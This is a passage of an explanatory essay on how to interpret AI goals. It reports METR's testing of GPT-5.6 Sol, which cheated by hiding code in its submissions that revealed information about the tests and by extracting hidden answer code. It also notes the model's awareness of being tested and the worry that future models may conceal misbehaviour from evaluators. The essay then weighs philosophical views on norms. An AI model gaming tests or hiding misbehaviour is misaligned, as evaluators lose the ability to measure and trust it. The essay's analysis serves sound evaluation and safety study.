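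The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

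| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The rule for handling cheating may also change which model looks better. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic.

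As with the chess program, we can choose to say that GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to do the tasks and failed when it cheated, or that it was trying to pass the tests and succeeded. But some of the uncertainty in the table comes from a lack of evidence rather than from that choice. The interval for 71 hours is so wide because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

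How we should count cheating depends on what we want to know, so the choice isn't simply arbitrary. Someone who wants finished software has good reason to count an exploit as a failure, since the software doesn't exist. But this rule may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Someone worried about computer security will want a separate count of exploits. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the figures partly depend on how clearly the instructions ruled cheating out.

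### Does shared practice decide what is correct?

Developers can't list every method a system shouldn't use, but the practices of the people around it may fill the gaps. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes normativity as correct behaviour, the vague idea people convey with the word "should". He regards norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people, and doubts that we should always think of them as the result of maximising something.

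Demski's main example is language. People learn English without knowing all its rules, and the rules they can state don't quite match how they speak. He infers that a machine could learn to behave correctly even if nobody could give it a perfect standard. It would have to treat all feedback as fallible, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. It would also have to learn from judgments about its methods, not just its results. METR makes a judgment of this kind when it fails a submission that passes every test.

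On a similar view, which draws on Wittgenstein's later work, people apply instructions in much the same way because they have had similar training and live together. A robot that throws the plates away when told to clear the table has made a mistake because people don't use the instruction that way, even though the words don't exclude it. *Alignment is social*, a talk on what AI developers can learn from human societies, emphasises institutions, arguing that courts, legislatures and even ordinary conversations create shared judgments about what is acceptable.

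Armstrong and Mindermann's results lend this view some support. People often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. If neither behaviour nor simplicity settles these questions, people must share other assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. We could say that she wanted it, or that the advertisement overrode what she wanted. Both interpretations fit the purchase, but a machine that assumes she wanted the product will show her more such advertisements. Most people would distinguish this advertisement from one that merely informed her, although a list of her purchases wouldn't show the difference.

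However, practice may not provide a single standard. Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's proposal for the Alignment Forum, objects that language has no single correct usage. For example, journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and both can be writing well. Likewise, a chess program that leaves its queen undefended is playing badly in a tournament but may be doing the right thing in a lesson for beginners, so somebody has to decide which practice the program belongs to. Jérémy also doubts that learning from feedback about feedback will always lead to the same norms, because the outcome may depend on the assumptions a system starts with. A whole community can also be wrong by its own standard, as the example of people who all forget to carry showed.

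### Predicting harm

Even a standard that everyone accepts specifies only what a system should do. Petersen imagines a superintelligent machine that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything else. He argues that it would be no less dangerous if philosophers decided that it had no genuine values. To protect ourselves, we need to know what the machine would do and in which circumstances, and agreeing on a different name for its goal wouldn't change its behavior.

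People use goals to predict what a large model will do next because nobody knows its whole policy. If we did, we could predict its actions without mentioning goals. The three extreme readings don't help us predict, because each contains the policy. We can't apply such a reading to a new situation unless we already know what the system will do there, just as we can't draw up Putnam's map for the rock in advance.

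The claim that the chess program aims for the best six-move score is much more useful than the claim that it aims to win. An opponent who believes the first claim can offer a pawn and set a trap for the queen that closes on the eighth move. If he knew only that the program aims to win, he would have no reason to expect the trap to work.

Some rival goals also lead to different predictions. A model that aims to do what its users ask and one that aims to pass tests will behave alike as long as the tests have no loopholes. If we put a loophole in a test, we can begin to tell them apart. This is harder if a model can recognise tests, and METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of being tested.

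METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR's judgment relies partly on OpenAI's own reports of incidents, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that behaves well and one that hides its misbehaviour could get the same results in every test but act differently when nobody is checking. METR thinks outside testers can't rule out hidden misbehaviour before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.
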